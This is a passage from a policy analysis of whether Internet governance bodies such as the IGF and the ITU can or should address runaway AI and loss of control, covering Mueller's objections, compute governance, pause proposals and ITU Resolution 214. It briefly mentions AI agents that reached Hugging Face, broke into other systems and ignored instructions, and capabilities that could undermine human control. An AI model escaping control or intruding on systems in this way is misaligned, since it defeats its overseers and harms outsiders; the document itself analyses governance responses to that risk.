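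On present evidence, though, Mueller is right that AI systems depend on people and their equipment. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that the agents that reached Hugging Face never copied themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure. If an AI runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can, in principle, turn it off.

### "AI" as distributed computing

Mueller's other argument does not depend on whether people fear extinction. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he contends that what people call AI is a worldwide ecosystem of computing devices, networks, digital data and software. Scientists had known since the 1940s that computing could lead to automatic control and machine learning, and AI then progressed as all four components steadily improved. He also argues that every problem people now attribute to AI came up earlier, as computing and the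 Internet developed.

If this is right, a government that sets out to govern AI in general has to govern nearly everything digital. It would need rules for data, chip manufacturing and sales, cloud companies and software, as well as effective Internet governance. To combat fraud with cloned voices, for example, a government could regulate the cloning software, the cloud service that runs it or the telephone network that carries the call, or it could prosecute the fraudster. All of these options existed before chatbots, and none requires a theory of AI. Mueller concludes that "'AI governance' is just digital governance". He warns that controlling the entire ecosystem would damage free expression and competition, and concentrate power in a world where no state has authority over all of it.

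The best reply is that the four components aren't equally hard to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) accepts that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to govern because they are easy to share. Chips are easier to govern because they are physical, and very few companies can supply the most important parts of the production process. A government could track purchases of tens of thousands of specialised chips without inspecting personal computers. It could use that information to find out who was training the largest models, or to enforce restrictions on them.

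Legislators have also written rules that don't apply to most computing. California's law on reporting loss-of-control incidents, Senate Bill 53, applies to developers of frontier AI, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* explains. The European Union's code applies to general-purpose models and classes loss of control as a systemic risk that companies must assess and reduce. In June 2026, a US executive order directed federal agencies to develop a classified test for whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models could give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners.

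The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) describes that order and objects to it, even though the scheme is voluntary, because national security agencies would review a communication technology before its release. It compares this to the US government's decision in the 1970s to classify encryption as a weapon, after which officials spent decades trying to keep strong encryption away from civilians. This fear about who would hold the power is reasonable, but the objection no longer rests on the claim that governments cannot separate frontier AI from the rest of computing.

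*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* raises some of the same concerns as Mueller. It warns that badly designed controls on computing power could harm privacy and centralise power, and that some of the proposals still need basic research. The controls may also become less effective over time. If developers learned to train dangerous models on modest hardware, a government could stop them only by monitoring large numbers of ordinary computers, and Mueller's description of the problem would become much more accurate.

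### Why one argument can fail without the other

Mueller's arguments about AGI and governability are separate, and he could be right about either one and wrong about the other. Even if AI is only computing, that doesn't rule out its becoming a superhuman agent, because being made of familiar parts doesn't limit what a system can do.

Whether general AI is dangerous is a separate question from whether AI can be governed as one object. Even if machines never become generally intelligent and never resist being switched off, AI might still be a distinct industry that one regulator could oversee, as aviation regulators oversee aircraft, for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as bias or fraud. If AI does begin to improve itself faster than people can follow, but the means of building it have spread across millions of ordinary computers, Mueller would be wrong about the danger but right that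 nobody can govern AI as one object. This would be the worst of the possible outcomes, because the threat would be real and no institution could control it.

The argument about AGI concerns whether there is anything to worry about, and the argument about distributed computing concerns whether an Internet body could do anything useful. Evidence for one therefore doesn't support the other. Someone who accepted only the argument about distributed computing might still want the IGF to hold a session on loss of control.

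### The dispute over a pause

The Internet Governance Project used both arguments against Anthropic in June 2026. Anthropic had said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. One reason it gave was that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, might make it harder for people to stay in control. The project replied that the same concern had led to calls for a pause in 2023, and that people were still around three years later. It added that US unemployment was only 4.3%.

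These observations prove little. The warnings were about systems more capable than those of 2023, so surviving the 2023 systems doesn't test the warnings, and the unemployment figure bears only on a claim about jobs. The project's argument about enforcement is much better. For a pause to be effective, every government and every firm in the industry would have to cooperate. The United States, China, Russia and others would have to trust one another enough to stop, and to let rivals inspect their most advanced hardware and software. Each would gain by cheating, and no one could force a large state to comply even after catching it. A working pause would require worldwide surveillance of computing.

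Anthropic's answer was to research ways of verifying a slowdown. The project doubts that this addresses the main obstacle. When it promoted a neutral international organisation to determine who was behind cyberattacks, it found that people knew what such a body should do, but rival states were unwilling to commit to it.

The danger that AI could escape control may be real even if states are too suspicious of one another to deal with it. A pause is also among the most demanding measures proposed. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* agrees that a pause would collapse as soon as one party suspected another of cheating. It recommends restraints that benefit each party whatever the others do, beginning with human control over lethal uses of AI. A company likewise has its own reasons to stop its agents from attacking outsiders, even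 if its competitors are careless. Internet bodies have most experience with rules of this kind.

### How near such systems are

Mueller wrote his two papers before most of the current evidence existed. In July 2025 there was still a respectable case that dangerous systems were a long way off. Brookings wrote that progress had slowed and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. It cited a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

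The claims about slow progress soon looked wrong. Seven months later, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI capabilities, including some that could undermine human control, had improved in test environments since January 2025. They also found progress in abilities related to automating AI research. The survey remains more credible, but it asked about one route to general intelligence and gave no date. A researcher could think that scaling alone would fail and still expect someone to find what else is needed soon.

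Forecasts differ widely. Brookings quotes a summary of industry opinion that AGI will arrive "by 2030, or sooner". LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2024 that it would take "years, maybe decades". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has since announced that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people's choices over the next year would have great consequences. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner whose work underlies much of modern AI, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20% and has said that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act.

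Averaging these statements would be a mistake because they are about different things. LeCun was estimating when AI would reach a certain level of ability. Hinton's percentage is a personal judgement about extinction, and his "maybe a year" is about politics. The speakers also have interests that may influence them. Wang's employer sells AI, so a warning about AI's power may also be advertising. Brookings discloses that Meta is one of its donors, though it says donors don't influence its findings. Good's failed forecast is another reason for caution.

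The evidence for an intelligence explosion is weaker than the evidence that AI is becoming more capable. AI systems can take over more research without making it much faster, and research can speed up without the acceleration sustaining itself. Chan and colleagues cite tentative estimates of returns to research effort, which are a reason to watch for an explosion but don't show that one has begun. Anthropic itself has written that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

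Bengio and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence to determine whether or how today's AI capabilities and tendencies would grow into a risk of losing control. Researchers lack detailed models of how it would happen and find it hard to say how capable a system must be before governments should require precautions. Abilities may also combine in ways that nobody yet understands. This uncertainty is as much a problem for Mueller, who calls the danger a myth, as for people who are sure that disaster is coming.

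### Priorities and mandates

Governments often prepare for events they think unlikely, so a case for governance doesn't need certainty that AI will cause a catastrophe. If Hinton's lower estimate were ten times too high, the chance of extinction would still be 1%, which is an expected loss of 80 million lives in a population of about 8 billion. But the 1% is only a guess, and the same calculation could justify almost any measure, however burdensome. The argument best supports measures that impose little burden or would be useful anyway. Incident reporting, for example, would reveal ordinary failures even if Mueller were right about AGI. Strict licensing of every AI application would be much harder to defend on these grounds.

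Mueller's case is strongest on priorities. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), a summary of his first argument, says that the myth of an omnipotent AGI diverts resources and attention from the immediate risks of particular applications. He would deal with those risks sector by sector, for example through copyright law when developers copy data from websites, or through the Food and Drug Administration when doctors use AI. Brookings also says that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms, but adds that research into why today's models misbehave may provide clues to controlling more powerful ones.

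An important gap in the sector-by-sector approach is that an AI system doing AI research inside the company that built it, unlike a medical product or a copyright dispute, may not belong to any existing regulator's sector. If an intelligence explosion is possible, it would probably start there. Mueller gives good reasons to keep the subject from crowding out everything else, but no good reason to leave it without an institution.

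Mueller's objection has much less bearing on mandates, because the likelihood and severity of a danger don't determine whether it falls within a body's mandate. The IGF may discuss emerging issues, so it could hold a session on superintelligence even if Mueller is right, and he could argue there that the fear is misplaced. ICANN's contracts cover domain names, not the training of AI models, whether or not he is right.

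The argument about distributed computing may even give Internet bodies a limited role. Mueller sees no clear line between governing AI applications and governing the rest of the digital world. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, similarly argues that AI governance can no longer stay separate from Internet governance, because people developed their ideas about the Internet assuming that its users were mainly human (reported in Hendrix, 2026, *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*). If AI and the Internet are parts of one ecosystem, an Internet body that deals with AI agents in its own part of that ecosystem is doing its existing job, but it would need another basis for governing all of AI.

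## The Internet Governance Forum: an open agenda without power to decide

The IGF has a stronger claim than any other Internet body to discuss runaway AI, but it has no power to act on those discussions. Governments designed it that way in 2005, when some wanted an intergovernmental council to oversee the Internet and others wanted to keep the existing arrangements. Both groups could accept a forum that discussed almost anything but made no decisions.

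### The mandate in the Tunis Agenda

Paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda gives the IGF twelve tasks. One is to identify emerging issues, "bring them to the attention of the relevant bodies and the general ..." and, where appropriate, make recommendations. Another is to "discuss issues that do not fall within the scope of any existing body". Governments weren't thinking of AI when they wrote either clause, but someone who wants to hold a session on superintelligence can rely on both, because the subject is emerging and no international body was responsible for it in 2005.

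The same paragraph can also be read as limiting the forum to Internet issues. Its list of tasks begins with public policy issues related to "key elements of Internet governance", which suggests that an emerging issue must have something to do with the Internet. On this reading, the IGF could discuss an AI agent that breaks into computers over the network, but not one that speeds up research inside its developer's data centre. The wording doesn't settle the question, because the clause on emerging issues doesn't mention the Internet. No court rules on what the IGF may discuss, and in practice the Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), which plans the programme, decides by accepting or rejecting sessions.

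Paragraph 77 limits the IGF's role. The forum has "no oversight function", does not replace any existing institution and takes no part in running the Internet from day to day. Governments described it as a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process". A government that wants less AI at the IGF can use the word "non-duplicative" to argue that the forum repeats other bodies' work. UNESCO, as DENIC notes, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The argument became stronger in August 2025, when the General Assembly created the UN AI Panel and the Global Dialogue specifically for AI. The IGF's defenders can reasonably answer that a forum meant to alert other bodies can hardly avoid the subjects those bodies work on.

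Suppose an IGF session persuades everyone present that AI companies should promptly report any system that escapes their control. The organisers write a summary. One of the IGF's volunteer networks may include the idea in its yearly paper, a diplomat may raise it at the Global Dialogue, and a legislator may draft a bill at home. Each step is voluntary, and a company that disliked the idea could ignore all of them until a parliament passed a law. The European Internet Forum, a discussion group led by members of the European Parliament, says the IGF has "no negotiated outcome" but informs and inspires policymakers.

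The IGF's lack of power to make binding rules also helps keep its agenda open. A government that expected a session to produce a binding rule would have good reason to fight over its title, speakers and summary. Since IGF sessions can't produce one, governments can let them go ahead and send a junior official or nobody. Giving the IGF more power might therefore make it harder to put superintelligence on the programme.

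### The WSIS+20 outcome

The IGF began with a five-year trial. Governments renewed it in 2010 and again in 2015, the second time for ten years. In December 2025 the General Assembly made it permanent in resolution 80/173, the outcome of WSIS+20. Permanence makes the IGF better suited to following a danger that could take decades to arrive, and the MAG has now begun planning up to 2030. But becoming permanent did not give the IGF any new powers.

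In DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment October to December 2025*, Kleinwächter recounts the negotiations. Governments objected to 55 of the 127 paragraphs, and two compromise drafts failed in the last week. On the night of 16 December, the governments agreed on a procedure instead. Any government with serious objections could state them in the plenary session, and in return none would ask for a vote.

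The objections he lists concern human rights, climate, gender, sanctions and other issues, but not AI. The G77, the main negotiating group of developing countries, clashed with the European Union, the United States and Britain over money. Together with China, it insisted on a task force to finance digital development, while the other side rejected any new independent institution. They settled on an internal ITU task force that is to make proposals by 2027. Both sides agreed that AI needed investment, so the concern about AI in this dispute was that poorer countries might miss out on it, not that it might escape control.

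The AI section of the August 2025 draft proposed building up skills and research using existing UN resources, according to the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence's *PNAI Policy Brief 2025* (2025). According to DENIC, the AI passages in the final text mostly repeat decisions that governments had taken elsewhere and treat the Global Digital Compact as the framework for the subject. The compact is the 2024 UN agreement that called for the UN AI Panel and the Global Dialogue. Kleinwächter describes the outcome as "very cautious" about the risks of AI and most other contested digital issues.

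The General Assembly therefore neither told the IGF to take up AI risk nor told it not to. People can draw opposite conclusions from this. The reference to the compact suggests that governments want the new bodies to deal with AI. But the Assembly also restated the broad definition of Internet governance, which Kleinwächter thinks is relevant to AI too, and made permanent a forum that had been discussing AI for years.

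The dispute over the role of governments matters more for what the IGF can do about AI. Russia and some governments from the global South wanted a "governmental track" inside the IGF, with a mandate to negotiate recommendations. The IGF's supporters refused because they thought it would turn an open forum into a negotiation between states. The compromise in paragraph 101 calls for dialogue between governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". In May 2026 an expert group published 68 recommendations for reforming the IGF, and proposed holding this dialogue as a "Government Dialogue" adapted from existing ministerial sessions. The MAG strongly supported the idea in June, on condition that the dialogue stayed within the multistakeholder model.

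A governmental track could have given the IGF a way to agree on a recommendation about loss of control. It would also have given governments a reason to argue over whether the subject belonged there. Companies and researchers, who know most about the systems, would probably have been excluded, as non-governmental groups were from the final WSIS+20 negotiations. The IGF's supporters chose to keep everyone in the discussion and give up the chance of an agreed text. That choice seems sensible while experts still disagree about the risk, but it would become a worse one if they agreed that something must be done.

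One advantage of the IGF over the UN's new AI bodies is that an IGF session on loss of control might attract American officials and companies that would not attend the same session at the Global Dialogue. The United States, home to most frontier AI companies, rejects the Global Dialogue and voted against appointing the panel's members. It nearly turned against the WSIS+20 outcome too, indicating after the first of the two failed compromise drafts that it would probably ask for a vote. A group of leading US technology companies then wrote to the State Department to urge continued support for the IGF and the multistakeholder approach. In the end, the US delegation distanced itself from many paragraphs but did not ask for a vote. American support for the IGF is weak evidence that these officials and companies would accept any limits, though, since the IGF can't impose them.

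The IGF also has a funding problem, because it became permanent before anyone had settled how to pay for it. The Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding before its session ended in September 2026, and Germany announced a contribution of one million euros.

### The policy network on AI

Most of the IGF's sustained work takes place between its annual meetings, in networks that anyone may join. The Policy Network on AI grew out of the 2022 meeting in Addis Ababa, where participants suggested that such a group could review how well organisations were applying the many existing AI principles. It started work in 2023 with a one-year mandate, which the MAG has since renewed. Its members meet online each month and write a report for the annual meeting.

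| Year | What the network worked on |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Compatibility between countries' AI rules; AI, gender and race; AI and the environment |
| 2024 | Liability for harm; environmental sustainability of generative AI; compatibility of rules and good practices; labour throughout AI's life cycle |
| 2025 | How the IGF could become a central platform for discussing AI; taking the network's messages to other AI forums |

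AGI, superintelligence and loss of control are not among these topics. Liability probably comes closest. If courts can make a developer pay for the damage its systems do, the developer has a reason to restrain an agent that might break into other companies' computers, just as it has a reason to correct a biased hiring tool. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does much less to discourage a gamble that will probably make the company rich but might cause damage far beyond its assets. It does nothing to discourage a gamble if the resulting damage would leave the courts unable to function.

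Compatible rules could also help with long-run risk if countries agreed on which abilities were dangerous and how to test for them. The network's topics allow that discussion but don't require it, so a participant who cared about the subject would have to bring it up.

The network's topics reflect the people it wants to serve. It set out to look at AI from the perspective of the global South, which it considers vital and usually missing from debates on AI policy. In a country that supplies workers for the AI industry but has no frontier laboratory, wages and working conditions are a more immediate concern than an intelligence explosion. This complicates one of the better arguments for using Internet bodies, that people exposed to the risk should have a say in it. People who are given a say may have other priorities, and the network's members have spent much of their time on issues other than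 that risk.

Lack of information may partly explain this. Few researchers on loss of control come to the IGF, and people who have never met one are unlikely to ask for a session on the subject. The network's choices would be more informative if its members had heard a good account of the evidence and then decided to work on something else. For now, those choices show what members considered important enough to work on, but they are much weaker evidence of whether members think the long-run danger is real.

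In 2025 the network mainly examined its own role. In its brief, it recommended that the IGF set up a dedicated AI policy track, with the network as a hub for coordinating the forum's AI work. It also wanted to prepare standard speaking points and map the world's AI forums, so that members attending them could present its views. It sent submissions to the consultations on WSIS+20 and on the new UN AI bodies. These are sensible methods for a group that cannot make decisions, but its submissions only have influence if decision-makers read and agree with them.

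The MAG reorganised this work in 2026. It chose four of 61 proposals for networks, on AI, cybersecurity, digital inclusion and open digital infrastructure. *IGF MAG approves four Policy Networks for 2026* (2026), by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports that these combine two older formats, the policy networks and the "best practice forums", and that the MAG expects them to produce material that policymakers can use. According to DENIC, the change effectively makes each network a sub-organisation of the IGF.

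Loss of control could come up in at least two of the new networks. The AI network might ask why an agent ignored its instructions, and the cybersecurity network might ask how it got into someone else's system. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in raises both questions, so the networks would have to share their findings. Rajendra Pratap Gupta, one of the AI network's two leaders, indicated his priorities in a submission to the IGF before taking the post. He asked for "frank discussions" and a "Jobs Summit", and wanted to stop the benefits of technology from going to a few large companies.

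### The Nairobi theme

The next annual meeting will take place in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026. Kenya, the host, proposed the theme "Governing the Future of Intelligence". Read literally, this would cover everything from homework chatbots to superintelligence, even where the Internet is not involved.

The MAG discussed the proposal in Nairobi from 24 to 26 June. Jennifer Chung, its chair, and Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, ran the meeting. According to the IGF's 2026 summary, participants broadly welcomed the ambition but suggested changes to strengthen the focus on Internet governance and avoid unintended readings of "governing" and "sovereignty". Kleinwächter reports that some members thought "governing" sounded too much like "government" and might upset the balance between states and everyone else. He says others pointed out that "intelligence" also means espionage,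 which led to questions about whether the IGF should invite the CIA, the FSB and Mossad.

By the end of the meeting, the MAG preferred "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence". Kenya accepted this, as the IGF's *Words to action* (2026) confirms, and the final version has the subtitle "Our Shared Responsibility". The MAG kept both words that people had complained about, but changed what the forum proposed to govern from intelligence to the Internet, with AI as the background. This is a useful correction for people who fear the forum is stretching its mandate. A theme about governing intelligence would have been hard to reconcile with a forum that has no power to govern and whose founding text is about the Internet.

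The new wording may not exclude much. The Secretariat has explained the theme as the relationship between AI, "other forms of intelligence", the future of the Internet, "and their governance", according to *Internet Governance Forum Secretariat Issues Call for Session Proposals for 2026 IGF* (2026), a notice from the Nigerian press-freedom group Media Rights Agenda. The last phrase brings the governance of AI back into the theme. It isn't clear what the other forms of intelligence are, and an organiser could probably include superintelligence there.

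The IGF's 2026 call for workshop proposals was also open to anyone from government, business, civil society or the technical community, and it especially encouraged newcomers and people from developing countries. An earlier request for topics brought in 246 submissions. The IGF's 2026 list shows 109 from civil society, 49 from the private sector, 37 from governments, 33 from the technical community and 18 from intergovernmental organisations. African contributors sent 85, more than any other region. One contributor, Ayse Arslan, proposed a track on governing AI in practice, including how to evaluate and audit AI and how to oversee foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Such a track could cover dangerous AI abilities without using the word "superintelligence".

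On 25 August the Secretariat published 728 session proposals, including workshops, short talks and networking events. CADE's *IGF 2026 makes submitted session proposals public* (2026) notes that publication meant only that a proposal had met the basic criteria. The MAG judges the workshops, and other formats have their own reviews. An organiser who wants a workshop on loss of control therefore has to convince the MAG with a good application, but doesn't need a government's permission.

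It is harder for the IGF to attract the people who know most about the risk. On 20 July 2026, 1,384 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", warning of a real risk that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They may have addressed Washington because it can regulate their employers and the IGF cannot. Proposals for IGF workshops were due on 31 July, eleven days after the statement, and a signatory who submitted one would have had to wait until December to speak.

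The forum meets once a year, which is slow for a subject that changes from month to month. The delay is a serious handicap in anything resembling an emergency. It does less harm to discussions of principle, such as who should have a say before a company automates its own research, because those questions will probably still be open at the next meeting.

### Liaisons with the UN AI Panel

Like Kleinwächter, EuroDIG, an annual European meeting on Internet governance and one of the IGF's regional counterparts, proposed on 26 May 2026 that the MAG and the UN AI Panel exchange liaisons. According to DENIC, these liaisons would have no vote. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment January to March 2026* (2026) describes a discussion paper in which the MAG's own strategy group had earlier suggested liaisons with the World Trade Organization, the Human Rights Council, several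 UN agencies and UN talks on cybersecurity.

A liaison typically sits in on another body's meetings, speaks when useful, and reports back. Internet bodies already appoint liaisons to one another. The IETF, for instance, has a non-voting liaison to ICANN's board. A liaison from the panel could tell the MAG which claims about loss of control have good evidence before the MAG chooses between competing workshops. The IGF's liaison could tell the panel what worries people in countries without AI laboratories, or explain how agents use Internet protocols.

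The proposal would carry out the IGF's task of bringing emerging issues to the attention of relevant bodies. It requires no change to the mandate and would probably cost little. It would also fit the role the Swiss government wanted for the IGF in a paper from early 2026, which was to identify issues and gather views from around the world, in close coordination with the Global Dialogue. People who want the forum to discuss AI more could support the proposal because it would give them access to expertise, and people who want less could support it because they could use the liaison to refer the subject to the panel.

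A liaison from the MAG could weaken the panel's scientific reputation, which depends on its independence. Governments might see a representative from a forum of interest groups as a lobbyist, even without a vote. The MAG also has no authority to decide what the Internet community thinks, so its liaison could pass on a range of opinions about superintelligence but not a position. Finally, the panel summarises existing research, so a liaison would not bring out worrying results that a company kept secret.

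EuroDIG presented the liaisons as a way to "resolve confusion about AI governance", but in the same sentence it wrongly credited WSIS+20 with creating the panel. The General Assembly had created it four months before that review ended, as part of carrying out the Global Digital Compact. The mistake is small, but it shows that even a meeting of specialists can confuse two UN processes. In June the MAG put off discussing liaisons.

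### The Internet Governance Labs

At its June meeting, the MAG also supported a trial of "Policy Labs", more interactive sessions on how new technologies affect the Internet and its governance, and asked for more time to discuss the details. The idea appears to have become the Internet Governance Labs, which DENIC says the European Union introduced.

CADE's *IGF opens call for Internet Governance Lab proposals* (2026) describes how the pilot in Nairobi is meant to work. Participants submit practical proposals for a specific problem that involves both AI and the Internet. The organisers select up to three, which the proposers present and people from different stakeholder groups then examine in a structured discussion. A lab could require speakers to defend a particular plan in front of the engineers, officials and activists it would affect, whereas speakers at an ordinary panel can call for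 responsible AI without saying who should do what.

The dispute is over whether the IGF needs another format. Critics find it hard to distinguish the labs from the policy networks and the "dynamic coalitions", more than 30 volunteer groups that work on particular subjects. The criticism has some merit, since each new format needs staff and attention from a forum with uncertain funding, and could duplicate existing discussions. A possible defence is that the networks spend a year developing ideas, whereas a lab tests a few existing ones. The AI network, for example, could write a proposal and send it to a lab. The labs would be much harder to justify if they began running their own year-round projects.

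The call limits the pilot to AI's effects on the Internet's architecture, operation, use, openness and governance. A scheme for tracing AI agents that attack computers online would clearly qualify, even if its author worried mainly about far more capable future agents. A plan to limit how much research a company may automate would be a poor fit, because the Internet plays only a small part in it. The labs therefore draw roughly the same boundary as the revised theme, but they apply it to particular proposals, which makes it easier to see what falls on each side.

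The deadline for lab proposals was 15 September, more than six weeks after the workshop deadline, so people had longer to respond to events over the summer. A proposal that did well in Nairobi would still need a standards body, a company or a government to adopt it. The lab could improve the proposal's chances of adoption by finding out beforehand who would object and why. It could also show that a popular idea doesn't work, which an IGF panel has little reason to do.

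## The ITU: the dispute over its resolution on artificial intelligence

Participants in the IGF can only discuss AI, but the ITU's member states can instruct an agency with staff and a budget on how to deal with it, mainly through resolutions. In 2022 they adopted Resolution 214, which is mostly about improving networks and ties most of the ITU's AI work to telecommunications. In 2026 the United States proposed replacing "artificial intelligence" in that resolution with "super intelligence," a term from the literature on runaway AI. It also proposed forbidding the ITU to support AI governance.

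### How governments direct the ITU

The ITU makes its main decisions at its Plenipotentiary Conference, which the ITU's *Virtual training on preparation of proposals for PP-26* (2026) calls its "highest policy-making body". The conference meets every four years, and all 194 member states may attend. Delegates elect the ITU's leaders, adopt its strategic and financial plans and set its policy goals, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference opens in Doha to tackle key global technology challenges* (2026). They can also amend the constitution and convention, the treaties that define the ITU's purpose. Each state has one vote, though delegates usually try to reach consensus. Companies and universities can join the technical work but have no vote at the conference.

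A resolution is much weaker than a treaty. In it, governments instruct the ITU's own officials and invite everyone else to act. If governments passed a resolution asking the ITU to study how AI agents identify themselves on a network, the Secretary-General would assign staff to the work. Engineers from governments and companies might then write a standard, which a state could put into law or ignore.

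A prohibition in a resolution can have more effect than an instruction, because ITU officials can't force an AI company to do anything, but they can stop running a course or close a working group if the ITU's members tell them to.

Between conferences, a Council of 48 states oversees the agency. The ITU's standards and development sectors also hold assemblies that pass their own resolutions, and both have passed one on AI. The standards assembly, meeting in New Delhi, adopted a resolution on AI "in support of" telecommunications that begins by recalling Resolution 214 (ITU, 2024). Egypt proposed the development sector's resolution, which delegates approved in Azerbaijan in 2025 after more than ten days of negotiation. According to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*, the resolution directs the sector to give technical help and training, above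 all to developing countries.

### Why governments argue over its remit

In CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant who writes on telecommunications, traces the ITU back to an 1850 meeting of telegraph operators in Vienna. The operators wanted messages to pass from one country's network to another's, and treaties between states were a natural way to arrange this. The Internet developed mostly outside the ITU, in bodies where engineers and companies had at least as much influence as governments. Governments that want more state control over the Internet therefore have a reason to bring Internet questions to the ITU, while governments and companies that prefer the multistakeholder bodies have an equally good reason to keep those questions out of it.

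The best-known dispute came in Dubai in 2012, when governments revised the International Telecommunication Regulations, the ITU's treaty on international telecommunications services. Eighty-nine states signed the new text. The United States and most European countries refused, largely because they feared it would give governments a way to influence Internet policy.

The argument has continued more quietly since then. USCIB, an association of US businesses, closely followed the 2022 conference's resolutions on AI and on Internet Protocol networks. CircleID's *Internet Governance* noted that the ITU received new proposals before Doha on Internet governance and on IPv6, the newer system of Internet addresses. The Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), which ministers approved in June, opposes any substantive revision of the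 treaty disputed in Dubai. It also calls for an ITU "focused on its mandate" that avoids repeating other organisations' work.

Some people want the ITU to do much more about AI. Hill (2025), in *Call for AI red lines*, asked the ITU's expert group on the treaty for binding provisions on the use of AI in international telecommunications services. Even this proposal covers only AI that telecommunications companies use, so it would not limit laboratory research on AI. Besides the European objection to reopening the treaty, the proposal faces opposition from the United States, which wants the ITU's constitution and convention left unchanged. In its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), dated 9 March, the United States argued that governments could change the agency's direction better through "more dynamic mechanisms".

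Governments now argue about AI in resolutions because these are easier to change than treaties. The ITU's *Proposals for new Resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) records proposals submitted to that year's conference, but governments did not adopt a resolution on AI until they met in Bucharest four years later. Rutkowski reports that the text combines a draft from the United States and Canada with another from European governments, so the government that proposed rewriting the resolution in 2026 had helped to write it.

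### Resolution 214, clause by clause

The resolution's full title is *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (ITU, 2022). Its opening paragraphs, which come before the instructions, create no duties but show how governments saw the ITU's place. They describe it as the UN's agency for telecommunications and for information and communication technologies (ICTs), a broad term that includes computers and networks. They credit other organisations, including UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with developing guidelines, standards and principles for AI. They also note that AI related to telecommunications brings "both opportunities and challenges".

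| Clause | What governments asked for | Tie to telecommunications |
|---|---|---|
| Resolves, i | The ITU should continue its AI work, including studies and training on AI that makes telecommunications more efficient | Explicit |
| Resolves, ii | It should foster telecommunications on which people can deploy AI | Explicit |
| Secretary-General, 1 | Coordinate the work under the resolution | Through the resolution's subject |
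| Secretary-General, 2 | Focus on networks that support AI and on AI that improves networks | Explicit |
| Secretary-General, 3 | Work with other UN agencies to bring AI's benefits to sustainable development | None |
| Secretary-General, 4 | Share advice, especially with developing countries, on AI in support of telecommunications | Explicit |
| Secretary-General, 5 | Look for opportunities to cooperate with other organisations | Through the resolution's subject |
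| Secretary-General, 6 | Report every year on any ITU activities related to AI | None |
| Directors of the three bureaux | Support their sectors' work on AI in support of telecommunications | Explicit |
| Council | Send the Secretary-General's report to member states | None |
| Members (by invitation) | Promote a common understanding of how AI and networks help each other, share experience and contribute to studies | Explicit |

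The two opening "resolves" clauses apply only "within its mandate and core competencies". Governments thus limited the ITU's AI work to what the agency may already do and, in most clauses, to AI related to networks. The ITU can clearly address an operator's use of machine learning to predict when a mobile network will be busy, but it can address a company's use of AI to design its next AI model only where the question is how to connect the company's data centres.

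The third instruction to the Secretary-General is much looser. It mentions AI for Good, the ITU's platform for applying AI to social problems, and requires no link to telecommunications. It therefore allows the ITU to work on AI in farming and medicine, provided that the ITU works with other UN agencies and the aim is sustainable development.

The resolution does not contain the words "governance", "regulation", "ethics" or "safety". Governments neither gave the ITU a task in these fields nor forbade it to work in them. They also did not define "artificial intelligence", which seemed harmless while everyone used the term in roughly the same way.

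### What the ITU has done with it

*International Telecommunication Union's Contribution to the priority theme*, a submission to a UN commission, describes an "ambitious programme on AI" guided by Resolution 214. The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025) told its Council that the AI work was growing rapidly and that demand from members was increasing. The 2026 edition describes a review that found more than 100 AI activities. Staff had checked which of them to expand, keep or close, and the ITU had asked for more money.

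Much of this is ordinary telecommunications work. The ITU counts over 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in preparation. Its engineers study how AI can balance the load on a network, test equipment or monitor the radio spectrum. One study group is writing standards on security threats from AI agents, trust between agents and managing agents' identities. These standards are the part of the programme most clearly connected to long-run risk, because they could make a runaway agent easier to trace.

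AI for Good takes up a large share of the March 2026 report. More than 11,000 people from 169 countries attended its 2025 summit and the WSIS+20 event held with it. The ITU also runs competitions for start-ups, helps with AI for disaster warnings, and works with the UN's food agency on an advice service for small farmers in Lesotho. These activities fit the Secretary-General's third instruction well, though some of them have little to do with networks.

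Other activities are harder to fit. In October 2025 the ITU launched a course on AI governance for participants from 33 countries, who study ethics, cybersecurity and law, and draft five-year governance plans for their countries. The ITU and UNESCO support a group of more than 60 UN bodies that has written ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI. In 2024 the ITU told its Council of 35 specifications and reports on AI in healthcare, some of which cover ethics and governance.

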